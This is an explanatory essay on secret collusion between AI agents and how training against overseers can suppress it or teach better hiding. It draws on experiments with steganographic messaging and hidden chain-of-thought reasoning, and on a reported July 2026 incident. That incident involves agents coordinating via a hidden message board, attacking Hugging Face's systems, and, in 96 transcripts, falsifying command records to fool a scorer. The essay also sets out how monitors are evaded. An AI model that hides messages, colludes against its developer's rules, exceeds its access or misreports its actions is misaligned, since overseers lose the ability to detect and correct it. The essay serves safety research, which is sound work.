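# Training AI agents and their overseers against each other: does stronger oversight stop hidden collusion or hide it better?

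## Colluding agents, hidden messages and the overseer

AI agents are programs, most of them now built on large language models, that carry out tasks in many steps and often exchange messages with other agents. Secret collusion happens when two or more agents use innocuous-looking messages to coordinate against their designer's rules. The usual defence is an overseer, a person or program (often another language model) that inspects the messages and can penalise, block or rewrite them. Developers can also train the agents on the overseer's verdicts and retrain the overseer on whatever the agents then produce. It is not yet clear whether such training stops collusion or only teaches agents to hide it better, and the direct evidence on language models is recent and small in scale.

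### A finding that must stay confidential

In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simple simulation of the problem. One agent works for a security provider and knows which of four connections is malicious. It has instructions to keep that finding confidential and to send only a summary of a public report, which gives no clue to the answer. A second agent works for the customer, reads the summary and chooses one connection to block. The pair scores whenever the second agent blocks the malicious one. Real assignments could involve a similar conflict between confidentiality and success. The paper gives the example of a military evacuation in which one agent holds classified intelligence about enemy positions and the other plans the routes without clearance to see it. Both agents do better if the intelligence leaks, but the leak could expose its source.

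The overseer is a monitor that sits between the two agents and only reads and judges text. It compares each summary with the public report and rejects anything that is unsupported or looks like disclosure or a code. The agents receive no codebook, and the malicious connection changes at random every round. After each round, both agents learn whether they succeeded, and the sender also sees which connection the receiver chose.

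By the end of ten 60-round games, with OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the receiver picked the right connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The monitor approved all the final messages. When the researchers swapped in a summary that the sender had written for a different connection, the receiver followed the swapped text in all 160 decisions tested. When they wiped the receiver's memory of earlier rounds, its accuracy on the original messages fell to 26.2%. So the secret was in the wording, and a receiver could read it only if it remembered the earlier rounds.

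The design favours leaking, because the report is useless for the task and the pair can beat 25% only by leaking. Not every model succeeded. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna got its messages past the monitor, but the receiver still performed at chance. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded as sender in three games out of ten. The experiment also did not train the models or change the monitor. The agents learned only from the growing record of their own game.

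### The prisoners' problem

Cryptographers have known this arrangement as the prisoners' problem since the early 1980s, when Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories described it. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape, but they can communicate only through messages that the warden's agents carry. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to fool one of them with a forged or altered message. The prisoners accept because they could not coordinate otherwise. They need a "subliminal channel", a way to pass information inside messages that the warden reads in full and finds harmless. They also need to authenticate each other's messages, because they expect forgeries.

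Simmons found that digital signatures can carry such a channel. Some signature schemes require the signer to supply a random number, and the signer can choose one that encodes a message. The same method works wherever a sender has several acceptable things to say. In a simpler experiment without a monitor, Dineen and colleagues gave the sender four ready-made summaries of one inspection report. All four had the same meaning, but the choice between them could carry two bits, enough to identify one of four secret values. Pairs of Sol agents reached 95% accuracy on this task.

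Steganography means hiding information in an ordinary-looking message so that an observer does not notice it. It differs from encryption, which makes a message unreadable but leaves it obvious that there is a secret. The ordinary text or image that carries the secret is called the cover, and the rule for turning the secret into features of the cover is the encoding scheme. Steganalysis is the detection of hidden messages, and a steganalyser is a classifier trained to do this.

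In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) define the sender's aim using information theory. The sender holds a secret m, and the receiver forms an estimate m̂ from the message. The channel works if the mutual information I(m; m̂) is greater than zero, meaning that the estimate contains some information about the secret. It counts as steganography only if an adversary who reads the whole message still cannot detect that a secret was sent. The oldest methods modify an existing text and rely on the observer's limitations. Others choose among innocent messages in a way that preserves their probability distribution, and in theory the best of these methods are undetectable.

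### What sender and receiver must have in common

A hidden message is useless to a receiver who cannot decode it. Motwani and colleagues list what the two sides must agree on without openly discussing it: which secret messages are possible, how to encode them and how to decode them. Some of the most secure methods also require a shared cipher or public keys, and the strongest requires a one-time pad, a string of random bits that both sides hold and use only once.

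Agents without a key can rely on convention instead. A Schelling point, or focal point, is a choice that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. Dineen and colleagues found something similar in language models when they asked separate copies of Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather. The copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. When the sender used that order, a receiver that had no previous contact with it identified every value correctly. When the researchers assigned the sentences in a conflicting order, the receiver got every value wrong at first, but feedback had corrected the mismatch by the eighth round.

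In the security simulation, a shared history served as a key, and a short one was enough. With only the latest eight rounds in memory, the receiver still answered 95.6% of the final checks correctly.

Two formulas from the same paper make it clear what the shared element contributes. Suppose there are K equally likely secrets s. Write q_S(m | s) for the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s, and q_R(s | m) for the probability that the receiver guesses s on reading m. The pair's actual accuracy is

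J = (1/K) Σ_s Σ_m q_S(m | s) · q_R(s | m),

and the best accuracy that any receiver could reach, if it knew the sender's habits perfectly, is

V = (1/K) Σ_m max_s q_S(m | s).

J can never exceed V. When V is high and J is low, the messages vary with the secret, but this receiver cannot tell how. An overseer without the agents' key or history has much the same trouble, but it can raise an alarm without decoding a message. It only has to notice that the wording is not what an honest sender would have produced.

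### Secret collusion and the powers of an overseer

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that deviates from the rules the system's designer intended. It is secret collusion when the agents use steganography to communicate through hidden channels that look innocuous. This definition requires a hidden message, but Motwani and colleagues note that simple learning algorithms can come to collude without any explicit channel of communication. An overseer that monitors messages would then have nothing to inspect.

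The definition also makes no claim about what the agents intend. Secret collusion can arise simply because training optimises a badly specified objective that rewards cooperation and penalises it only when it is detected.

Overseers differ in what they can see and change. In Motwani and colleagues' scheme, a passive overseer only reads. It may see just the messages, or also the agents' internal states, which lets it run copies of the agents to see how they would behave. An active overseer can also insert messages into the conversation and, with deeper access, change the agents' states. Simmons's warden is active because he forges and alters letters. A paraphraser, a model that rewrites each message before delivery to try to destroy anything hidden in its wording, is also active. The monitor in the security simulation only reads and judges messages, though its verdict decides whether they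 go through. Motwani and colleagues' scheme even allows the agents to encrypt their messages as long as the overseer can decrypt them, which is roughly the condition Simmons's warden sets.

### The training loop

A language model assigns probabilities to what it might write next, based on its parameters, the numbers inside the network. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward function gives the result a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that whatever preceded a high reward becomes more likely. Nobody has to specify how to earn the reward, so a trick that nobody foresaw becomes more common if it earns one. A penalty makes behaviour rarer in the same way, but it can only act on behaviour that somebody or something has detected. Earlier research that Dineen and colleagues review had already shown that agents trained together by reinforcement learning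 can invent their own signalling protocols.

With an overseer in the picture, training runs in a loop:

1. The agents work on a task and exchange messages.
2. The overseer inspects the messages and gives them a score or a verdict.
3. The training algorithm combines that score with the reward for the task and updates the agents.
4. The developers may update the overseer on the new messages, and the loop starts again.

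A fixed overseer never changes, so the developers leave out step 4. Any blind spot it starts with remains throughout training, and the agents have the whole of that time to stumble on it. With a strengthened overseer, the developers switch to a stricter version between training runs, perhaps one with fuller instructions or a more capable model. A co-trained overseer is updated repeatedly on the senders' latest output, so a new encoding scheme can appear in its training data soon after the senders start to use it. Results from one arrangement do not necessarily apply to another. A trick that survives a whole run against a fixed overseer might last a few rounds against a co-trained one, or co-training might push the senders towards something harder to find.

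If the overseer catches less and less as training goes on, either the collusion has stopped (suppression) or it continues in a form the overseer does not catch (displacement). Detections fall in both cases, so telling them apart requires an independent check on whether the secret still arrives. Dineen and colleagues could make that check because they had planted the secret themselves. The monitor's log showed every message from the Sol agents as compliant, but in the same games the receiver found the malicious connection almost every time. Outside the laboratory there is often no planted secret to test for.

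When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was the sender, the monitor let through only 10% of the model's final messages. The receiver did worse than chance because every rejected message counted as a failure. Blocking this many messages can stop a leak, but it also stopped most of the legitimate summaries.

### One model writing to itself

Some of the relevant evidence comes from single models. Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model writes this text piece by piece, using what it has already written, so the early part works rather like a message to the same model a moment later. If training penalises the model whenever a monitor flags that text, the model is under much the same pressure as a sender, because it still has to pass the information on but plain wording now lowers its reward. Experimenters like this set-up because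 it needs only one model and one reward, and because the final answer gives some indication of whether the information got through.

A single model writing to itself is only partly like two colluding agents. It uses the same parameters to write and to read, so a change in how it writes comes with a change in how it reads. Two separate agents have to find a common scheme, and they can fail. In the sentence-choice experiment, Sol read Sonnet's choices well above chance, but with the roles reversed Sonnet made the same guess on every final check. Researchers call a passage load-bearing when the model needs its specific tokens (the words or parts of words it writes) to reach its result. A single model's chain of thought is only sometimes load-bearing, because the model can do part of the work internally, whereas an agent with no other source for a secret must get it from the message. A model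 reasoning alone also has no second principal whose secrets it could betray. Single-model experiments are therefore good evidence about whether a penalty on text can produce encoded text, but much weaker evidence about whether two agents will arrive at the same code.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Agents have already coordinated on a large scale against their developer's rules outside a designed experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in sandboxes that should have kept the agents apart. Many agents had mistakenly been given tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository, and some went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices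 on behalf of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the unsanctioned message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

This was collusion in the ordinary sense, but the messages Wijk and colleagues describe were not steganographic. The agents wrote them as directory names in abbreviated but readable English, most starting with "zz" so they would sort to the top of the listing. They uploaded files in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. With an OpenAI researcher, the investigators looked at the 18.8 million other entries in the same part of the repository and found nothing that resembled deliberate communication. That is only weak evidence against hidden messages, since a well-hidden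 message would not resemble communication either.

Agents did use other forms of concealment. They gave malicious code bland descriptions such as "isolated diagnostics". In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent falsified the record of its commands to make it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. These were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts. OpenAI had not set up such a check. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to search the material and cannot rule out subtler cases.

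The agents in the OpenAI incident changed channels because the old one was gone, so the incident is not evidence that senders and an overseer adapted to each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents left plain-text notes in files in May. In early July the company took the compromised repository offline and restricted access to its replacement, and on July 8 agents began putting messages in directory names. The staff who changed the repository were responding to an outage and a security breach, and the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet grasped the significance of the message board. OpenAI's chronology mentions no detector whose verdicts on these messages fed back into the agents' training.

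## How the overseer's penalty steers what senders learn

Whether an overseer's penalty suppresses collusion or displaces it depends first on which pays the agents better, honesty or concealment.

Motwani and colleagues set out the incentive in a few lines. Each agent has an objective J = g + h, where g is its goal, such as the value of an investment portfolio, and h covers the conditions on reaching it, such as committing no fraud. (J here is something to maximise, not the receiver's accuracy.) The agents can behave normally (f), collude openly (f_c) or collude secretly (f_sc). The argument assumes two things:

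- g(f_sc) = g(f_c) > g(f). Collusion helps with the goal, and it helps just as much when it is hidden.
- h(f_sc) = h(f) > h(f_c). Collusion costs the agents something only if the overseer catches it.

Secret collusion then has the highest J, because it does better than normal behaviour on g with the same h, and better than open collusion on h with the same g. Motwani and colleagues also rank normal behaviour above open collusion, which further assumes that the penalty outweighs the gain from colluding. If the penalty were smaller than the gain, open collusion would rank above normal behaviour but still below secret collusion.

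Senders can learn to hide collusion without any intent to deceive if their training algorithm maximises g + h and h penalises only detected collusion. Communication can also make a task easier, so a hidden channel may help even in tasks that nobody expected to encourage collusion.

Both assumptions favor the colluders. Hiding a message usually reduces how much information it can carry, as Motwani and colleagues point out, and a real overseer will catch some hidden messages.

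### A reward with a penalty in it

In training, the goal and the conditions become a single number. Let y be everything the agents write in one attempt at a task, T(y) the task reward, S(y) the overseer's score (higher means more suspicious) and λ a weight that the developers choose. The agents receive

R(y) = T(y) − λ · S(y).

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) trained single models on rewards of this form, rewarding correct answers and penalizing forbidden words in the chain of thought.

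The numbers in this example are invented. Two agents can do a task honestly, collude in plain words, or collude through hidden messages that lose a little information. The penalty weight λ is 1.

| Behaviour | Task reward | Overseer's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Open collusion | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Hidden collusion | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Hiding therefore earns a higher total than honesty. Suppose the developers then bring in a better overseer, which gives the hidden messages a score of 0.6. The total for hiding falls to 0.3, below the 0.45 for honesty.

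The general condition follows from comparing the two totals. Hidden collusion beats honesty when T_hidden − λ · S_hidden is greater than T_honest − λ · S_honest, which rearranges to

S_hidden − S_honest < (T_hidden − T_honest) / λ.

The left side is the gap in suspicion between a hidden message and an honest one. The right side is the task advantage of colluding divided by the penalty weight, which comes to 0.4 in the example. The gap was 0.15 with the original overseer and 0.55 with the better one.

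Developers can also keep the original overseer and raise λ. The totals then change as follows.

| λ | Honest | Open collusion | Hidden collusion | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.92 | 0.88 | Open |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Hidden |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Hidden |
| 3 | 0.35 | −1.40 | 0.30 | Honest |

A heavier penalty makes hiding collusion more attractive relative to colluding openly, because the overseer scores open collusion much higher than hidden collusion. It also makes hiding less attractive relative to honesty, but much more slowly, because the overseer gives hidden and honest messages similar scores. Hiding is the senders' best option when λ, the size of the penalty, is between 1/6 and 8/3. In that range, a developer who increases the penalty sees open collusion disappear from the logs, but senders still do best by hiding it. Above 8/3, the penalty suppresses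 hidden collusion too. But if the overseer scores hidden and honest messages alike, no penalty is large enough to do so.

False alarms hurt the developer in the same way. The honest agents' score of 0.05 is already a small false alarm. If it rises to 0.15, the gap between honest and hidden messages shrinks to 0.05, and honesty earns the higher reward only when λ is above 8, three times the earlier figure. If honest messages look more suspicious than hidden ones, perhaps because the colluders have learned to write blandly, raising λ trains agents away from honesty.

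*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports a similar result for training with an unreliable reward checker. The direction of learning depends on the rate at which the checker accepts good outputs minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. Bad outputs die out if this difference is positive, drift in frequency if it is zero, and take over if it is negative. For an overseer that only passes or rejects messages, the difference equals S_hidden − S_honest. Any positive difference is enough in that analysis because bad outputs have no advantage of their own. Collusion does have an advantage, so the difference must be large enough to cancel it.

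### Training can only reinforce what the agents try

The totals show which behaviour would score best, but training may never reach it. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of the policy gradient, and *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) gives a basic form that treats a whole response as one action:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x) ].

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with parameters θ writes y when given task x, and E is the average over the model's own outputs. In practice, the algorithm samples a limited number of outputs and adjusts the parameters to make each one more likely, in proportion to its reward. Most versions first subtract an average reward, so that below-average outputs become less likely. An output the model never produced contributes nothing to the sum, so the model can improve only on attempts it has already sampled (*Nudging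 Beyond the Comfort Zone*, 2026).

A hidden code that would pay very well may therefore never catch on. If the agents use it once in a thousand attempts, and the algorithm draws eight attempts at a time, 99.2% of the batches will not contain it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, studied what happens to rare successes in such batches, using a common method called GRPO that compares each attempt with the others in its group. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from it. If the rewards differ but the rare success is missing, the update strengthens the commoner successes, and because probabilities must sum to one, the rare success can become rarer still. For a reward that is simply right or wrong, the chance of such an update is

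(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N,

where N is the group size, μ the probability of any success and τ that of the rare one. Groups of intermediate size run the greatest risk. Very small groups often produce no update at all, and very large ones usually include the rare success.

So honest successes can crowd out a hidden code before it has earned any reward. But this depends on the code not being sampled by chance, and in long training it eventually will be. A code that appears in one of every thousand samples would appear about eight times in a thousand groups of eight.

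Developers often add another brake, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy under this combined objective:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(y) / β),

where π₀ is the starting model and β the strength of the brake. In the invented example with λ = 1, hidden collusion beats honesty by 0.25. Suppose the starting model is a thousand times more likely to be honest. With β = 0.1, the best policy is still about 80 times more likely to be honest than to collude secretly. With β = 0.03, it is about four times more likely to collude secretly. The overseer and its penalty are the same in both cases.

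Even without this constraint, policy-gradient training keeps a model close to its starting point to some extent. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, training settles on whichever of the best-scoring policies is closest to the starting model. This suggests that senders' first disguises will look like ordinary language, which is consistent with the synonyms that appeared when Skaf and colleagues banned successive lists of words.

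Their experiments also give some idea of how hard it is to find a code. In one task, a small model tracked the state of a coin and lost reward for naming its sides. The companion post, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, reports that only one of three final runs learned to solve the task and avoid the penalty. In successful runs, the reward often stayed flat for a while and then rose sharply. The model learned a code quickly and consistently when the researchers suggested one in the prompt, and it also learned faster when they added ready-made coded solutions to the training batches. The reward for using a code was available throughout, so the hard part was finding one by chance. However, the monitor was a fixed word filter, and leading laboratories draw far more samples in their training runs.

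Two separate agents should find it harder, since both have to arrive at the same code. If each independently tries its half of the scheme in 1% of attempts, they succeed together in one attempt out of 10,000. Shared conventions improve those odds. When Motwani and colleagues asked copies of GPT-4 to settle on an encoding scheme without communicating, they agreed 56% of the time on simple schemes and 16% on complex ones. Copies of GPT-3.5 agreed 12% and 6% of the time. These are old models, and Dineen and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that recent ones depend much less on chance.

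### Where the collusion can go

One possible outcome is that collusion stops, as the developers want, but agents can also get there by no longer saying anything useful. Skaf and colleagues expected that a penalty on the chain of thought could teach the model to leave it empty, so they also penalized very short responses. An overseer that rejects too much could similarly teach agents to send each other empty messages.

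The agents may instead keep passing the secret in their messages but switch to a less visible encoding, using wording that the overseer scores lower. The threshold applies separately to each possible encoding, so deterring the agents from using one does not by itself deter them from using the others.

The agents can also avoid the channel the overseer watches. A single model may do the forbidden reasoning internally and write none of it down, which Skaf and colleagues call internalised reasoning. Agents in a market can signal through the size or timing of their bids. They may not even need to signal, because each can watch the others' prices and conclude that competing hard does not pay. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this tacit collusion and cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose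 by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors. The algorithms were not language models and had no explicit way to communicate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns developers not to train agents against the signal that detects open collusion, because doing so encourages other kinds. The warning is an argument, not an experimental result, but the threshold supports it. Agents that collude outside the channel can send honest messages, so the gap in suspicion is zero and any task advantage makes collusion more rewarding than honesty, whatever the value of λ.

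### A test with lie detectors

The closest experimental check on the threshold is a study of lying, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025). The researchers built about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. Simulated labellers scored an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. The lie detector was a simple classifier that read a language model's internal activity. It stayed fixed and affected training only through the labels. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO.

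If the detector catches a share p of lies, the average lie is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p, which is more than the truth is worth only when p is below one third. Catching half of all lies should therefore have been enough to make honesty the better choice. But the trained models lied in over 85% of their answers when the detector caught less than about 75% of lies, and became mostly honest only above that level.

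The calculation is rough because the labels were probabilistic and the reward model had to learn from them. But the mismatch probably arises mainly because a model can learn during training to tell the lies its detector misses, which are harder to catch than the average lie. The lying models evaded their training detector almost every time. The threshold therefore has to hold for the least detectable version of a behaviour that training can find. An overseer's average score on the collusion it has seen so far will overstate how well it deters collusion.

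The strength of the brake on moving away from the starting model also mattered. With a detector that caught around 70% of lies, a strong brake brought lying close to zero, while a weak one produced about 90% undetected lies. With a detector that caught around 90%, the brake made much less difference, apparently because the reward model had too few successful lies to learn from. When Cundy and Gleave switched to DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers rather than the model's own attempts, lying stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. These results fit the sampling argument, since a model that cannot try out variations has trouble finding the ones that work. Cundy and Gleave doubt that strong brakes are practical for the largest models, whose developers have been using weaker and weaker ones.

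The experiment tested single models that lied, so it leaves out the problem two agents would have in finding a common code. A less accurate detector might be enough to keep two agents honest, but nobody has measured this.

### How quickly the overseer tightens

Cundy and Gleave trained a model against a weak detector, and many of the model's lies scored below the detector's cut-off but well above truthful answers. A stricter cut-off would have caught them but also raised more false alarms. If training continued under the new cut-off, however, the model could adapt again, and the size of the step might then matter.

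In the invented example with λ = 0.5, open collusion earns 0.60 and honesty earns 0.475, so the agents can learn to collude first and then hide it gradually. Their reward would rise from 0.60 to 0.70 for a half-hidden message, with a task reward of 0.95 and an overseer's score of 0.5, and to 0.80 for a fully hidden one. With λ = 1, open collusion earns less than honesty and the same half-hidden message earns only as much as honesty, so honest agents would have to jump straight to a well-hidden code to earn more. A weak penalty that grows slowly could therefore lead agents to learn concealment that they would not have learned under a strong penalty from the start.

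Skaf and colleagues tightened the penalty gradually to help their models find an encoding. They applied no penalty at first, so the model could learn the task, and then added forbidden words in stages. They also kept the penalty from exceeding 1, so it could not overpower the task reward, by setting it at 1 − e^(−kn), where n is the weighted count of forbidden words and k is a constant. The companion post explains that if the penalty on single letters came too early, the model could cut its reasoning to almost nothing and fail the task. The researchers did not test these choices separately, so the evidence that gradual tightening encourages encoding is only suggestive.

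A developer who wants to suppress collusion might put the strictest overseer in place before the agents have learned that collusion is rewarded. This could eliminate useful messages too. The approach also depends on the agents starting without a code, but the Sol agents in the security simulation worked one out during play without any training.

### Removing the payoff

Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that under their method, the best policy is still to lie whenever the detector will miss it. Any penalty on detected collusion likewise leaves an incentive to collude undetected. The alternative is to reduce the task advantage of hiding, T_hidden − T_honest. If that advantage is zero, agents gain nothing by hiding messages even when the overseer is useless, and an overseer that finds hidden messages only slightly more suspicious than honest ones makes honesty the better policy.

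Developers can sometimes remove the sender's incentive to collude through how they divide rewards. Motwani and colleagues' inequalities have to hold for each agent, so both the sender and the receiver must gain from colluding. In the security simulation, the two agents shared a score. If the sender's score had depended only on the quality of its summary, leaking the secret would not have raised it. But the sender would also have had no incentive to write a summary that the receiver could use, and developers usually put agents together because they want them to help each other.

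In other cases, the payoff from colluding is what the agents are supposed to pursue. A petrol station's owner wants higher margins, and a pricing algorithm that earns them by not competing does well on its only measure. Removing that payoff would require a different objective that separates margins earned by good pricing from margins earned by collusion. Motwani and colleagues point out that objectives for complex tasks are hard to specify, which is why developers turn to an overseer.

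## What language models learn when the monitor gets stricter

When a model gets past a monitor, the obvious response is to close the gap and train again. Skaf and colleagues did this with their word filter, one of the simplest kinds of monitor. It checks only for words on a list, regardless of what the text means, so the model isn't penalized for any wording the list leaves out.

### Longer lists of forbidden words

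In the arithmetic task, a model with 3 billion parameters multiplied two numbers by splitting the problem into parts and writing out the steps. The researchers first banned one multiplication symbol, and the model replaced it with a word. When they extended the list of banned terms to seven, the model switched to a different symbol. They then used a language model to suggest synonyms, expanding the list to about 70, and the trained model ended up using a character that looks almost identical to the first banned symbol.

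Each time the list of forbidden wording grew, the model switched to other wording but kept the same method of calculation. A person reading the last version could still have followed it easily. The longer lists may have slowed learning a little. Training took roughly 60, 80 and 110 minutes to settle for the three lists, but some of that increase could come from the way the researchers phased in the penalties.

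The model had to multiply to complete the task, though, so it could only write the steps differently or fail. Colluding agents can usually do their job without colluding, for a lower reward, so a stricter monitor might lead them to stop if hiding messages no longer earned them more than honest work. The arithmetic task can't test this because it penalizes something the model needs to do.

### Codes that carry information

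The model came closer to using a code in the coin-flip task than when it swapped one multiplication sign for another. In the successful runs, it tracked the coin with arbitrary labels unrelated to the banned words, and the labels differed between runs.

Skaf and colleagues tested whether the model used the labels to track the coin or tracked it inside the network. They started the model's reasoning with one of its own labels, always the same one, whatever the coin's true state. Accuracy on 320 problems fell from 98% to 56% with one label and 55% with the other, while a similar opening without a label left it at 98%. A fixed label is right about half the time, so a model that relied on it completely would score about 50%. The drop to near that level shows that the model relied on the encoded text. They ran this check only on the coin-flip task, so the evidence that the other substitutes carried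 information is more indirect.

### Names the monitor never listed

In the theory-of-mind task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about what the characters in a story know or believe. It lost reward when its reasoning contained certain characters' names. The researchers used some names only in the test stories, so the model was never penalized for them.

The model also wrote the held-back names less often, replacing them with nicknames, initials and other stand-ins. It had learned to avoid names in general, not just those on the list. Accuracy fell when names had almost vanished from the reasoning and recovered as the stand-ins spread, which suggests that the model needed some way to refer to the characters. Real names never disappeared completely, and their use settled at an intermediate level where the model incurred some penalty in exchange for accuracy.

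Skaf and colleagues worry, for example, that a developer who penalises swearing in the chain of thought could teach a model to disguise its wording in general, and that the model might later disguise reasoning about something dangerous. They did not test whether this happens. Character names are a clearly defined class, and it is hard to predict how far a habit learned on a vaguer class would spread. Some of the substitutes they catalogued look as much like confusion as concealment. In one, the model decides that a name in the question must be a typing error and carries on with a different character.

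The researchers also had to close several loopholes. When they added the penalty to the task score, the model produced random text without names and ignored the question. The penalty applied only inside the section marked for reasoning, and the model often reasoned outside it. In early runs, an instruction about how to format the final answer carried over into the reasoning and inadvertently gave the model a way past the filter.

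### Hidden messages and hidden reasoning

A monitor that interprets the meaning of text would probably detect many of these substitutes. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained models against such a monitor and distinguished three easily confused skills.

| Skill | Works something out while writing | Looks innocuous |
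|---|---|---|
| Hidden messaging | No | Yes |
| Encoded reasoning | Yes | No |
| Hidden reasoning | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a model has to pass on the total of a column of figures. In hidden messaging, the model already knows the total and conceals it in a paragraph of travel advice. In encoded reasoning, it adds up the figures on the page in a private shorthand that nobody else can read but anyone can see is odd. In hidden reasoning, it does the addition inside the travel advice, concealing each running total in the text and reading it back to produce the next one.

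By this classification, Skaf and colleagues' models learned encoded reasoning. Skaf and colleagues call text "steganographic" if the model relies on it for its reasoning and a particular monitor misses it, even if a better monitor would catch it, whereas Schulz and colleagues require the text to seem to be about something else. According to Schulz and colleagues' summary of earlier work, hidden messaging and encoded reasoning had already emerged under reinforcement learning against a monitor, but hidden reasoning had not.

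### Training against a monitor that reads for meaning

Schulz and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the monitor, which scored each text from 1 to 10 for content that did not seem to serve the visible task. They kept the monitor fixed while they trained the writer, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The writer had to answer a mathematics question and, in the same text, record the successive states of something with two possible values, much like the coin.

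The reward was the share of hidden values that a decoder could recover, multiplied by a discount for suspicion, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. In the main runs, a text with the lowest suspicion score kept its full reward for accuracy, and one with the highest kept a tenth. A bland text with nothing hidden in it earned little more than guessing would bring, whereas if the penalty had been subtracted, such a text would at least have benefited from avoiding it. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can hide information when it has every incentive to do so, and gives little evidence about whether a model would choose to.

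The researchers supplied an encoding scheme in one set of runs and let the model design its own in another. Guessing would recover 50% of the values in either set.

| Skill | Scheme supplied | Scheme designed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded reasoning | Near-perfect almost immediately | 98% within 100 steps |
| Hidden messaging | Near-perfect within about 100 steps | 99% within 140 steps |
| Hidden reasoning | 69% after 760 steps | 54–59% from step 100 to step 280 |

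The encoded-reasoning run with a supplied scheme had no monitor. The same discount applied to hidden messaging and hidden reasoning, so pressure to look innocent does not explain the gap between them.

The 69% is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model got the first of the five values right but was close to chance from the third onwards. Schulz and colleagues think it worked out the first few values internally and then wrote them down, which would mean it used the hidden text only for messaging and never learned to use it as a notepad.

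The monitor's suspicion score ended at 1.1 in the messaging run and 1.0 in the hidden-reasoning run. A developer could not have told from these scores alone in which run the information arrived and in which most of it was lost.

### Showing the model how

Schulz and colleagues fine-tuned six models with between 30 billion and 975 billion parameters. They used texts that already had the hidden values correctly in place, so that the models would not have to find the skill by chance.

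Hidden reasoning reached 95% accuracy in six of the eleven model-task pairs, taking between 2.4 and 20 times as many training steps as messaging. Some of the remaining runs stopped after about twice the messaging budget, but others failed with about ten times as much.

The success that took the most training was the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on a running sum, which needed 500 steps for messaging and 10,200 for hidden reasoning. For the first 4,300 steps, it did not get a single full sequence right. Its accuracy was still below 10% at around step 9,500, then passed 90% within about 900 more steps. A developer testing the model for hidden reasoning would have found almost no sign of it for most of training, even shortly before the model had a working skill.

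Schulz and colleagues suggest that hidden reasoning is difficult because the network must do so much at once. In the single pass that produces each token, it has to recover the last hidden value, update it, conceal the new one and continue a sensible answer to an unrelated question. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. The experiments were not designed to test this explanation.

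### A cover with room to spare

The same 35-billion-parameter model learned hidden reasoning easily when the visible task changed to the knapsack problem, in which it has to choose which items to pack without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers asked it to list a series of trial packings before naming the best. The choice of trial packings is supposed to be arbitrary, so it can carry information without making the answer worse. Within about twenty steps, the model went from chance to 100% accuracy on nine hidden values, while the monitor's average suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. The penalty was milder in these runs, since even the most suspicious text kept half its reward for accuracy. But on the earlier task the model had still failed after 760 steps, and that difference is too large to attribute to the milder penalty.

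These runs rewarded every correct hidden value, which is more help than a model would get in practice. Schulz and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer and again discounting the reward for suspicion. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed around chance for all 40 steps. A 397-billion-parameter model reached 100% by step 30, and its intermediate hidden values became correct too, although nothing rewarded them. The model's instructions included the scheme, but it learned during training to use it to reach the answer.

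Tampering gave a result similar to the coin-flip test. When the researchers changed one hidden value in the text of the two successful reinforcement-learning runs, 84% of the later values followed the error in one run and 71% in the other, so the models were relying on the hidden text.

Recent models may not need the training. Given instructions and a few examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tracked 24 hidden updates in the knapsack cover and gave the right final answer 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. None of the other eight models tested sustained the hidden sequence. Schulz and colleagues point out that transcripts of working agents are full of arbitrary choices, such as variable names in code.

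### What subtlety costs the sender

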